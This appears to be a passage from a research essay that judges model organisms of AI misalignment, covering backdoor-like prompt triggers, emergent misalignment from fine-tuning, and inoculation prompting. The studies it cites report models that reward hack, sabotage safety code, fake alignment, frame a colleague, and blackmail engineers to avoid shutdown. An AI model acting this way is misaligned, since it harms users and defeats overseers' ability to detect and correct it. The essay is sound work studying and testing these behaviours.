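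A sleeper agent's cue switches on misbehaviour that training has already put into the weights, and the model behaves well again as soon as the cue is gone. In a vulnerable rat, the depression does not exist until stress produces it. Sleeper agents are therefore not a counterexample, even though one could call such a model vulnerable and treat its cue as what makes it ill.

AI agents that keep notes from one task to the next are a harder case. A message that such an agent reads on Monday could affect everything it does that week, although its weights stay the same. If the organism is the whole system, including its notes, then a prompt can transform it. In the experiments discussed here, each test begins with a fresh conversation, so it is reasonable to treat the weights as the organism. How a prompt trigger relates to the resulting behaviour is a question of induction validity.

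### Text about AI as an early cause

Language models learn about AI from what people have written about it, including much fiction in which machines turn on their makers. A model that learns from such text how an AI is expected to behave might become misaligned as a result. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this self-fulfilling misalignment and ran the first controlled test of it in *Alignment Pretraining*.

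The researchers trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One model received ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI using a list of banned terms, which flagged about 9% of the documents. The other two received ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems misbehaved in one model's synthetic documents and behaved well in the other's. The researchers gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions and recorded how often it chose the misaligned one. They had written synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

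| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. Documents about misaligned AI added six percentage points on questions that resembled them and nothing on the rest. The model trained on little discussion of AI is stronger evidence that ordinary text does harm, although the list of banned terms also removed some documents unrelated to misaligned AI.

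Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training: about two million example conversations, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. Much of the difference remained. With a prompt describing it as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on documents about aligned AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on documents about misaligned AI now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. When they added the documents only near the end of base-model training, some of the increase in misalignment persisted after post-training.

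The experiment has limits. The models are small, a forced choice between two actions is very different from acting in the world, and the post-training included no reinforcement learning. The researchers trained each model only once, so their error bars reflect variation between prompt wordings but not between training runs.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests the same idea on a stronger model, about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model the company released in 2025. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model. They trained one on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and the third on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, without any safety training that might have hidden the effect.

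On the original two-choice questions, the three versions scored in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller than in the earlier study. On tests less similar to the documents, the differences largely disappeared. The versions trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same on most tests of ordinary conversation, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. The version trained on misaligned documents behaved better than the one trained on aligned documents on one benchmark, but worse in a blackmail scenario. On tasks in which the model acted as an agent, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI made only one version of each kind, and its researchers note that 340 million tokens of documents may be too few, or that midtraining may be too late to add them.

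Both studies mainly measured a direct effect. The first compared models that had no harmful training after pretraining, so the higher misalignment was already present without a trigger. In the second, the later training was ordinary reasoning training, which improved the models' behaviour on nearly all the conversational tests. This is a good way to test whether the early effect lasts, but it tests vulnerability poorly, because a vulnerable animal looks healthy until something stresses it. Three models that look alike after ordinary training could still differ in how they would respond to harmful training.

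A bad early environment also may not make a model more vulnerable, since experiments with animals have found both greater vulnerability and greater resilience. *Bridging Basic and Clinical Research in Early Life Adversity* describes experiments that suppressed a gene called *Otx2* in a reward region of the juvenile brain. This made the animals more susceptible to stress, much as early adversity does, and they showed depressive-like behaviour after a second exposure to stress in adulthood. But Mancini, Marchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Social Defeat Stress during Early Adolescence Confers Resilience*, exposed adolescent male rats to defeat by other rats and found that this protected them against prolonged stress in adulthood. The language model that improved after reading about misaligned AI may be a similar case, though a single training run is weak evidence.

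### Narrow fine-tuning as a later cause

Betley and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known training trigger in *Emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding exercises in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight open questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave essentially none. Dubiński and colleagues, who include four of the original researchers, list praise for Nazis, factual lies and dangerous medical advice among the results. Accuracy on a standard test of truthfulness fell to 47.4%.

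The controls made the cause fairly specific. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment (2025)*, the effect did not arise when the training examples contained secure code, or when they contained insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. So neither fine-tuning on code nor the insecure code itself was enough. It mattered that the assistant gave the user something harmful without the user's knowledge. (Later work found that the teaching version can leave some conditional misalignment, which appears only when a prompt resembles the training data.)

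*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts surveyed before publication had not expected this result. It also describes improved model organisms made with other harmful datasets. These gave coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% for earlier ones, and included models as small as half a billion parameters. Coherence matters because if a third of a model's answers make no sense, some of its apparent misalignment may be general damage. Experimenters check whether a helpless rat can still move its legs for the same reason.

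Studies disagree about how reliably the trigger works. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect across three families of models and many sizes. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 openly available models. Larger models were more susceptible. Misalignment appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, and in a medical version of the experiment, stopping early avoided the spread to untruthfulness in 67% of cases. The datasets probably account for some of the disagreement. These results show that the base model and the amount of training both matter, as the animal and the amount of stress would in an animal model. They also show that a single rating for "emergent misalignment" would cover experiments with quite different triggers.

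### Reward hacking as a later cause

In reinforcement learning on coding tasks, the reward usually depends on whether the model's program passes a set of tests. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task, for instance by making the program exit before any test runs.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the consequences of reward hacking in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published in November 2025. They told a pretrained model about reward hacks, either in its prompt or by training it on synthetic documents about them. They then ran reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's own production training that were vulnerable to the hacks. This training rewarded nothing worse than cheating on tests, but once the model had learned to cheat, it also cooperated with malicious actors, reasoned about harmful goals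 and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers had it work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

Outsiders cannot check this directly, because they have neither Anthropic's models nor its training environments. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) therefore rebuilt the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. When the prompt described the hacks, all four models learned to cheat under most training settings, but broader misalignment followed only sometimes. When the models had learned about the hacks from documents alone, the two Olmo models cheated and the two GPT-OSS models did not. The Olmo models then averaged between 5.7% and 12.8% misalignment across several tests. Most of this came from a single test in which the model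 could frame a human colleague to expand its role, which one version did 65% of the time. The smaller Olmo model also drifted slightly towards misalignment in a comparison run where cheating was impossible.

MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that the documents alone did not increase misalignment, but Golechha and colleagues found an increase in two of their four models before any reinforcement learning. Some of the final misalignment in those two models may have come from the documents rather than from learning to cheat.

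### How closely these causes resemble real ones

Each of these causes has some counterpart in the way companies train language models.

| Cause in the experiment | Counterpart in real development | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining documents about misaligned AI | Web text and fiction about AI | Researchers wrote many of the documents to match the test questions |
| Fine-tuning on insecure code alone | Harmful examples that slip into a training set | Real training sets contain mostly harmless examples |
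| Reinforcement learning on coding tasks with loopholes | The same, with loopholes that nobody noticed | Researchers chose tasks with known loopholes and told the model about them |

Reward hacking resembles real development most closely. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) cites a 2025 report by the evaluation group METR that leading commercial models were already reward hacking, so developers apply this trigger by accident. The insecure code experiment scores lower on triggering validity, because no company would fine-tune a product only on sabotaged code. Dubiński and colleagues also found that replacing even a tenth of the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations nearly eliminated misaligned answers to standard questions. The experiment is still worth running because it isolates a cause cleanly, but that does not improve its triggering validity.

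For Belzung and Lemoine, a cause's meaning to the organism matters, so physical likeness is only part of the comparison. AI researchers have an advantage over animal researchers here because they can change what an action means while keeping the action the same. They did this with the requests for insecure code for teaching, and they also do it with inoculation prompting, in which they tell the model during training that cheating on the tests is acceptable. Jose and Stastny used inoculation prompting on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model made by Meta. The inoculated models cheated like the uninoculated ones but scored about as low on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat.

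This is good evidence that cheating triggers misalignment only when the model has reason to treat it as forbidden. A real training run with the same loopholes could therefore have different results if its instructions were different. But when Golechha and colleagues tried several such prompts on the smaller Olmo model, inoculated versions showed the highest misalignment on two of their tests. That experiment was probably a weak test, because it used a setting they later found tends to reduce emergent misalignment.

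### Varying the early and later causes independently

To show that an early cause creates vulnerability, researchers need at least four groups of models. They would pretrain models on one of two mixtures of text, for example one with documents about misaligned AI and one with the same number of neutral documents. They would then give some models of each kind harmful later training and the rest harmless later training. The numbers in this table are invented to show what vulnerability would look like.

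| Misaligned answers (invented numbers) | Harmless later training | Harmful later training |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral documents | 2% | 10% |
| Documents about misaligned AI | 4% | 35% |

In this example the documents alone add 2 points and the harmful training alone adds 8. If the effects simply added together, models with both would give misaligned answers 12% of the time. They actually do so 35% of the time, so the interaction is

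(35 − 4) − (10 − 2) = 23 percentage points.

If the bottom right figure had been 12%, the documents would have had a small direct effect and created no extra vulnerability on this measure.

Percentages can mislead when they start near zero, because a small shift in an underlying tendency may not show until something else has brought the model close to a threshold. Researchers can check for this by multiplying odds instead of adding percentages. The documents roughly double the odds of a misaligned answer (from 2% to 4%), and harmful training multiplies them by about 5.4 (from 2% to 10%). Together these effects would give about 18%, so 35% is still more than they predict. A result of 18% would be harder to interpret, because it would suggest that exposed models are at greater practical risk from the same trigger without any special interaction between the two causes.

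One advantage of language models for this design is that researchers can copy a pretrained model exactly and give the copies different later training, whereas no two rats are identical when the stress begins. But in reinforcement learning a model learns from answers it produces itself, so an early exposure that makes it more likely to cheat also gives it more training in cheating. Predisposition and exposure are then linked, as Illius and colleagues found in people. Researchers can avoid this by fine-tuning every model on the same fixed set of harmful examples, though this makes the trigger less realistic.

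Tice and colleagues ran an experiment close to this one in an appendix. They fine-tuned each of their four models separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. All twelve fine-tuned models became broadly misaligned, and no kind of pretraining gave consistent protection. The model that had read about aligned AI made far fewer misaligned choices before fine-tuning, but was still susceptible. This is evidence against the idea that text about AI makes a model much more or less vulnerable to these triggers, at least at this size and with one pretraining run per condition. The triggers could also have been strong enough to hide a modest difference in vulnerability, just as a severe enough stress would make almost any rat ill.

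*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods (2026)* reports some sign of vulnerability in a much simpler setting. The researchers trained models from scratch in an artificial world in which tasks have an aligned and a misaligned version. They varied how much of the misaligned version the models saw in pretraining, trained them all to behave well, then retrained them on a narrow set of misaligned examples. For an easy task, early exposure made little difference to how far the misalignment spread. For a hard task, the ratio of the spread to the change in the retrained area rose with early exposure, from about 0.20 to about 0.37. The researchers suggest that when a task is hard, a model needs early exposure to form the representations through which misalignment later spreads.

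They consider the same experiment in natural language too expensive to run at a meaningful scale, which may be too pessimistic. Tice and colleagues put the cost of each of their models at about $35,000, so five pretraining runs for each of two mixtures would cost around $350,000, and the later fine-tuning would add relatively little. A large AI company could easily afford this for small models, though not for its best ones.

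The clearest pattern so far comes from Jose and Stastny. They trained the Llama model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults, hoping that later cheating would do no wider harm. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so cheating was rewarded. When questioned, even under pressure, the model accepted the documents' message. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents.

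| Average misalignment score, one test left out | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to cheat | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Model trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

The same trigger therefore raised misalignment about four times as much in the exposed model. Reinforcement learning on a version of the tasks without loopholes accounts for only about 0.036 of the larger increase. Jose and Stastny repeated the reinforcement learning four or five times in each condition, and the final difference between the two kinds of cheating model was larger than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.016).

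This looks like vulnerability, with three reservations. The table leaves out a test in which the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system, because the documents alone had raised the score on it from about 0 to about 0.9, leaving little room for a trigger to add anything. The documents also taught the model about the hacks, and it began to cheat sooner. Jose and Stastny argue that the earlier start did not give it more training in cheating overall, since learning nearly stops once every attempt succeeds. They also added the documents after the model had finished its post-training, so the exposure came before the trigger but not early in the model's development.

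A second experiment in the same paper has a cleaner result, though on a trait other than misalignment. Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 19,000 documents claiming that AI systems which cheat also tend to judge actions by their consequences. Neither the documents nor learning to cheat had much effect alone on the model's answers to ethical questions. When the model read the documents and then learned to cheat, it gave markedly more answers based on consequences. An early exposure can therefore have almost no visible effect until a later event, as the staged account of depression requires. No one has tested at a realistic scale whether text about AI in a model's ordinary pretraining has this kind of delayed effect on misalignment.

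### When the target's causes are unknown

Pathogenic validity depends on whether a model organism became misaligned in the same way as the system it represents. Golechha and colleagues point out that biologists can examine the species they want to understand, while alignment researchers don't have their target models and don't know what those will look like. It seems, then, that nobody can judge pathogenic validity for the future systems that concern safety researchers most, because nobody knows how those systems would become misaligned.

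The objection holds for future systems but applies less to present ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic's Claude 4 models showed agentic misalignment when assessed during training, for example by blackmailing engineers in a fictional scenario to avoid shutdown. Nobody had planted this behaviour, so researchers can compare model organisms with at least one real case. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic traces the behaviour to internet text and fiction that portray AI as deceptive and intent on self-preservation. The experiments on pretraining make this explanation plausible but do not show that it is true of Claude.

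For future systems, Golechha and colleagues propose that a model organism should match a plausible training story, an account of how the target could come to exist. This is a sensible substitute as long as researchers treat the story as a hypothesis. They can judge how well an organism matches a system trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with unnoticed loopholes, and revise that judgement if developers change their methods. Psychiatrists do something similar when they rate a stressed rat against the diathesis-stress theory, for which the evidence in people is mixed.

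Golechha and colleagues go further and expect that if the training stories are roughly the same, the internal representations will roughly match too. Their own results are a reason for caution, because nearly the same training made some of their four models misaligned and left others largely unaffected. Since similar training did not reliably produce similar behaviour, the claim that it produces a shared internal mechanism needs separate evidence.

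## Induction validity: when misalignment appears

A realistic cause can have an unrealistic effect, so researchers also need to assess the link between the two. A model organism has induction validity if changing the cause changes the organism's behaviour as it would change the target's. Researchers can vary a training trigger by changing how much harmful data the model learns from, and a prompt trigger by asking the same question with and without the cue.

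Belzung and Lemoine held that researchers should assess this link without examining the mechanism behind it. This suits language models, because researchers need only control the training data and prompts, then score the answers. Dubiński and colleagues ran many of their experiments on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service without access to the weights. The drawback is that two models can behave alike for different internal reasons.

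### The comparisons a test needs

Let *m*(*d*, *c*) be the percentage of misaligned answers a model gives when a share *d* of its fine-tuning examples was harmful and the prompt contains cue *c*. A dose-response curve shows how *m* changes with *d* while the prompts stay the same. A matched-prompt test keeps *d* fixed and changes only the cue. Some cues would bring out bad answers from any model, so researchers also need a control model that had no harmful training. The part of the cue's effect that comes from the harmful training is then

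[*m*(*d*, *c*) − *m*(*d*, no cue)] − [*m*(0, *c*) − *m*(0, no cue)].

A cue also makes the prompt longer and adds a new subject, so researchers need to compare it with a neutral cue of the same form. In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on bad security advice plus a fifth as many harmless examples, then asked it general questions such as how to make a quick buck. In some prompts the user first mentioned changing administrator passwords, and in others reorganising recipe cards. The model gave misaligned answers 1.9% of the time with no remark, 1.1% after everyday remarks and 18.9% after remarks about security, so the increase came from the subject of the remark.

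A cue can also change what the question means. If a user mentions stomach pain and then complains of boredom, a model trained on bad medical advice may give bad medical advice, which is the narrow behaviour it learned rather than broad misalignment. Mai and Kaczér therefore looked separately at prompts that nobody would read as a request for security advice, and the rate was still 17.0%. Dubiński and colleagues dealt with the same problem by discarding answers that consisted of code or recipes.

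The dose is also hard to isolate. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports large drops in misalignment when researchers rewrote advice as coding exercises, or coding exercises as advice, without changing the content. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that results depended on seemingly minor properties of the training data, and recommends controlling for response length. Even harmless data may have an effect. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning four models on good answers about a subject such as privacy made them more misaligned on that subject. Researchers therefore have to measure misalignment in the zero-dose condition, where the training data is harmless, rather than assume there is none.

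### Poisoned fish recipes

In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues made the presence of fish or seafood the only feature that separated harmful examples from harmless ones. They used a language model to write recipes for 3,000 fish and seafood dishes, each with something dangerous in it, such as crushed oleander leaves in the baked cod. The model also wrote ordinary recipes for 3,000 other dishes. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were dangerous.

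The models answered the eight open questions from the original emergent misalignment experiment and versions of them about fish or the sea. The GPT-4o model trained on 20% poisoned recipes gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. It gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions. It also did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness.

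The separation was less clear in GPT-4.1. The paper's main text reports a zero rate of misaligned answers to ordinary questions for every mixture, but an appendix reports some at higher doses. GPT-4.1 gave some even at 10%.

Mai and Kaczér repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and found the same general pattern with a different cue. The model gave misaligned answers 5.4% of the time with no cue, 17.8% after a remark about the sea and 25.3% after a remark about cooking. Cooking was the stronger cue even though it was a poor guide to which training recipes were poisoned, since four fifths of them were harmless. A researcher could therefore correctly predict from GPT-4o that Qwen would have a prompt trigger, but still be wrong about which prompts would produce the most misaligned answers.

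### Insecure code mixed with ordinary conversation

In the recipe experiment, the harmful and harmless examples had the same form. Real training sets combine very different kinds of text, so Dubiński and colleagues also mixed the insecure code from the original experiment with helpful answers to everyday questions. They varied the share of insecure code from 0% to 100% and trained at least three models at each level. They asked each model the eight questions with and without a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. The system prompt told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

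| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, no system prompt | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, no system prompt | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

When 20% of GPT-4o's training data was insecure code, testing it with only the standard questions would suggest that the harmful data had almost no effect. With the coding prompt, more than a fifth of its answers were misaligned. These answers showed the broad misbehaviour of the original experiment rather than bad code. Models trained on only 5% insecure code still gave some misaligned answers with the coding prompt.

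The two dose-response curves also have different shapes. With the coding prompt, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers was already high when 20% of the training data was insecure code, and it rose by less than three percentage points between 20% and 90%. Without the prompt, the rate stayed near zero up to 90%, although GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time in the original experiment. A researcher could therefore find either an early plateau or a threshold in the same models, depending on the prompt.

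Belzung and Lemoine wanted the response to have the same shape in the model and the target, but averaging across questions can hide that shape. On some questions, misalignment under the coding prompt did not rise steadily with the dose. When the user offered to grant the model one wish, for example, the rate peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell. On other questions, misalignment appeared suddenly above a certain dose. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models each at 20%, 50% and 90% insecure code, and the confidence intervals at the peaks and troughs did not overlap, so chance differences between training runs are an unlikely explanation. Suppose one question has rates of 10%, 30% and 10% at three rising doses, and another has 0%, 0% and 40%. The averages are 5%, 15% and 25%, which suggests a steady rise that neither question shows.

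Other coding contexts also raised misalignment. Putting a question inside a web application template raised it more than adding that the user was a Python programmer. The general pattern also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, with both insecure code and bad security advice. But Mai and Kaczér found that Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the same kind of mixture with insecure code, gave few misaligned answers with or without a coding prompt.

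### Harmless training after harmful training

A developer who finds a problem may try to fix it with further training. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful conversations. After 10,000 conversations, almost none of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. With the coding prompt, 0.41% were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it, and the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions.

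About one answer in 240 was misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The difference is real but small, so the later training had removed most of the conditional misalignment as well. This is much weaker evidence of a hidden problem than the 22.3% in the mixing experiment. In a more realistic setting, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment from chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

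### Cues in training data that are entirely harmful

In these mixtures, models could learn the cue by contrast, because harmless examples lacked it. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) tested whether models need that contrast by fine-tuning three open models only on harmful medical advice. Every question ended with an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag.

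| Model | Misaligned answers without the instruction | Misaligned answers with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

Adding harmless medical advice without the instruction made little difference, so the models did not need the contrast. Saxena calls the effect semantic containment because the misalignment stays within a context that the model recognises by its meaning. In support, he shows that rewording the instruction only lowered Qwen's rate from 21.8% to 10–11%. In another experiment, every training prompt told the model to begin by saying "it looks like a duck". Changing "looks" to "quacks" in the test prompt raised the rate from 17.5% to 23.8%.

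These tests show that the trigger need not be an exact string of words. They are weaker evidence that the model responds to meaning rather than individual words, because the reworded instructions still mentioned the start and end tags and the other sentences still mentioned a duck. A better test would use both a paraphrase that shares no important words with the trigger and a sentence that shares those words but means something else.

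Containment was also incomplete in some subjects. After training on risky financial advice, the three models gave misaligned answers 6% to 16% of the time without the instruction and 21% to 40% of the time with it. Saxena suggests that ideas such as risk and return are so common that a model cannot easily confine what it learns about them. The original insecure-code model was also only partly contained. It misbehaved on ordinary questions, but far more often (65% of the time) when the prompts resembled its training data.

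### Why a feature of the data becomes a trigger

Mai and Kaczér attribute conditional misalignment to a spurious correlation. If remarks about security appear in training only before bad answers, a model can lower its training loss by giving bad answers whenever it sees such a remark, whatever the user asks. If this is right, showing the model the same remarks before good answers should weaken the trigger.

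They tested this on models trained on bad security, legal and medical advice. Each model also received the same number of harmless examples. In one version, these were all ordinary questions with good answers. In the other versions, half of the harmless examples were copies of the other half, either unchanged or with a remark added to the question. The table gives the rate of misaligned answers after a remark about the subject of the harmful data.

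| Harmless examples | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copies | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Unchanged copies | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Copies with remarks from everyday conversations | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Copies with remarks from the harmful examples | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

The last row is good evidence for their explanation, because the models still gave bad advice when asked about the subject itself. The row above it fits the explanation less well, because everyday remarks removed most of the effect without breaking the link between security remarks and bad answers. These examples may have taught the models to answer the user's request instead of reacting to what came before it. The experiment deliberately changes the link between cue and behaviour, which is stronger evidence than finding the link in a finished model.

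### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, researchers train a model with an instruction that permits or requests the bad behaviour, then remove the instruction before testing or deploying the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, while prompting it to speak Spanish. Without the prompt, the model answered in English but still used capitals. They report that the method also reduces emergent misalignment.

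Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation can leave a prompt trigger behind. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt that described it as a malicious, evil assistant. The resulting models gave misaligned answers under quite innocent system prompts, such as one describing a direct, honest assistant. The original GPT-4.1 did not, and neither did models trained on secure code, so the innocent prompts alone were not responsible. (The malicious prompt also brings out bad answers, but it asks for them, so it is poor evidence of a hidden trigger.)

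An experiment with a Hitler persona shows that training can reverse the effect of a sentence. Researchers had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless personal answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When a question used the distinctive format of the 90 biographical examples, the models said their name was Hitler 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues then trained new models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these almost never gave the name without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time with the inoculation prompt. In the models trained without inoculation, the same sentence had lowered the rate from 31% to zero.

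Prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt also brought the persona back, including one that told the model never to adopt unexpected characters. But results varied greatly between training runs. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some inoculated models never gave the name and others gave it 90% of the time. That prompt had also raised the rate to 69% in models without inoculation, so inoculation was not the only cause of its effect. With a different inoculation prompt, only close paraphrases brought the persona back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that a prompt's wording only partly predicts whether it will bring the persona back.

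Milder framing had a similar effect. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when a prompt mentioned preparing material for a class. Only 0.3% of GPT-4o models' answers were misaligned under the same prompt.

The source of the training answers also matters, because in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated models while training them to give obviously false answers to trivia questions. Under the inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when another model had written its training answers and 11.6% when it had written them itself. The difference was larger for DeepSeek-V3.1 (18.4% and 2.1%) but very small for Qwen3-32B (16.1% and 15.1%).

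They also ranked answers from five models by how improbable they were under the model being trained, measured by average −log *p*. In DeepSeek, misalignment under the inoculation prompt rose from 0.2% with the most probable answers to 8.7% at the fourth of five levels, then fell slightly at the fifth. Fine-tuning on text from other sources may therefore exaggerate the conditional misalignment that inoculation would leave after reinforcement learning. The size of the difference depends on the model, and these experiments only approximate reinforcement learning.

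### How conditional learning confounds tests of inoculation

Researchers usually test inoculation by training one model with the inoculation prompt and another without it, then testing both without it. Riché and nielsrolf (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, point out that this comparison mixes two possible effects. The inoculation prompt may explain the bad behaviour, so that the model does not learn it as a general habit. But only the inoculated model is tested with a different prompt from the one used in training, so its behaviour might improve just because the familiar prompt is missing.

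They separated these explanations by training models with irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about Venus. If inoculation works only by explaining the behaviour, an irrelevant prompt should have no effect. In their three experiments on emergent misalignment, at least one irrelevant prompt reduced it. When they replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of paraphrases, so that the model could not rely on one familiar sentence, the protection largely disappeared in the insecure-code and reward-hacking experiments. But in the experiment with Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant prompts did not suppress either trait.

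They also point out that a prompt describing exactly what the data teaches, such as an instruction to write insecure code, can make the model produce the output it is being trained to produce from the start. Training then has little left to change, so the model's later good behaviour does not show that the prompt protected it from learning anything in particular.

These experiments used small models and one training run per condition. Riché and nielsrolf think that inoculation, when it works well, mainly involves a real effect on the unwanted trait, so their criticism concerns the size of the effect more than its existence. The criticism applies to any test of induction validity in which the intervention changes the training prompt. Training with an irrelevant prompt is an easy control to add, and researchers can also test every model under a third prompt that none of them saw in training.

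Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, trace the problem to applying one prompt to every example, which gives the model no examples of where the unwanted behaviour should stop. When they trained on a small number of safe examples with varied prompts, the behaviour appeared less often under unrelated prompts, including kinds left out of training.

### What a clean test can establish

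A training trigger can create a prompt trigger. A clean result on standard questions therefore does not rule out an effect of harmful training, because the questions may lack the cue that the model learned to respond to.

Asking more standard questions doesn't solve this. If a model gives no misaligned answers in 800 independent attempts, its true rate on prompts of that kind is probably below about 0.4% (three divided by 800, a common approximation for a 95% limit). The figure says nothing about other kinds of prompt. If a fraction *q* of the prompts in real use contain the cue, the overall rate is

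*q* × *m*(*d*, cue) + (1 − *q*) × *m*(*d*, no cue).

For GPT-4o at 20% insecure code, if a tenth of prompts resembled the coding prompt (*q* = 0.1), the first term alone would be 2.2%. In standard tests *q* is zero, but a coding assistant might regularly receive such prompts.

Researchers who know the training data can build cues from it, but others must guess, and the Hitler experiment shows how hard that can be. A test that finds no misalignment can still be reassuring, since many harmful datasets leave fairly obvious cues, but the report should state which contexts the researchers tried.

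### When an artificial cause reveals a real relation

No company would train a model on poisoned fish recipes, so the experiment has poor triggering validity. It could still have good induction validity if, in real training too, whatever distinguishes the harmful examples becomes a cue for broad misbehaviour. Similarly, a rat's response to a drug dose can be informative even if no patient receives the drug the way the rat does.

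Conditional misalignment is more likely to carry over to realistic training runs if it appears with many kinds of data and many models. Researchers have found it with recipes, code and several kinds of bad advice, but the exceptions matter as much, and insecure code in Qwen2.5-7B is one. Researchers would learn more by using the model organism to predict which cue will trigger misalignment in a realistic training run, and roughly how often, before testing for it. They could then add harmless examples containing the cue to the training data and check whether the trigger weakens in both the organism and the realistic run.

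Calling two relations the same also requires a standard. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* uses an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin. This is better than relying on the lack of a significant difference, because a small experiment may miss a large difference. In three models with different pretraining, inoculation lowered emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and its effects matched within three percentage points. The models all started at similar rates and ended near zero, so equivalence was fairly easy to show. Comparing whole dose-response curves would be a stricter test.

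None of this establishes induction validity without data from the target, because the criterion compares a relation in the organism with the corresponding relation in the target, and studying the organism reveals only the first. For future systems, we know no more about the target's relation than about the causes.

Researchers can obtain some of the missing data for current systems. Anyone with access to a deployed model can send it matched prompts and compare the answers, at little cost and without changing the model. Linking a prompt trigger to its cause in training is harder and requires the developer's records. A developer that finds a faulty batch of data, such as coding tasks with broken tests, could compare versions of the model saved before and after training on it, using prompts that do and do not resemble the batch. Repeating that stage of training with different shares of the faulty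 data would give a dose-response curve for something close to the real system.

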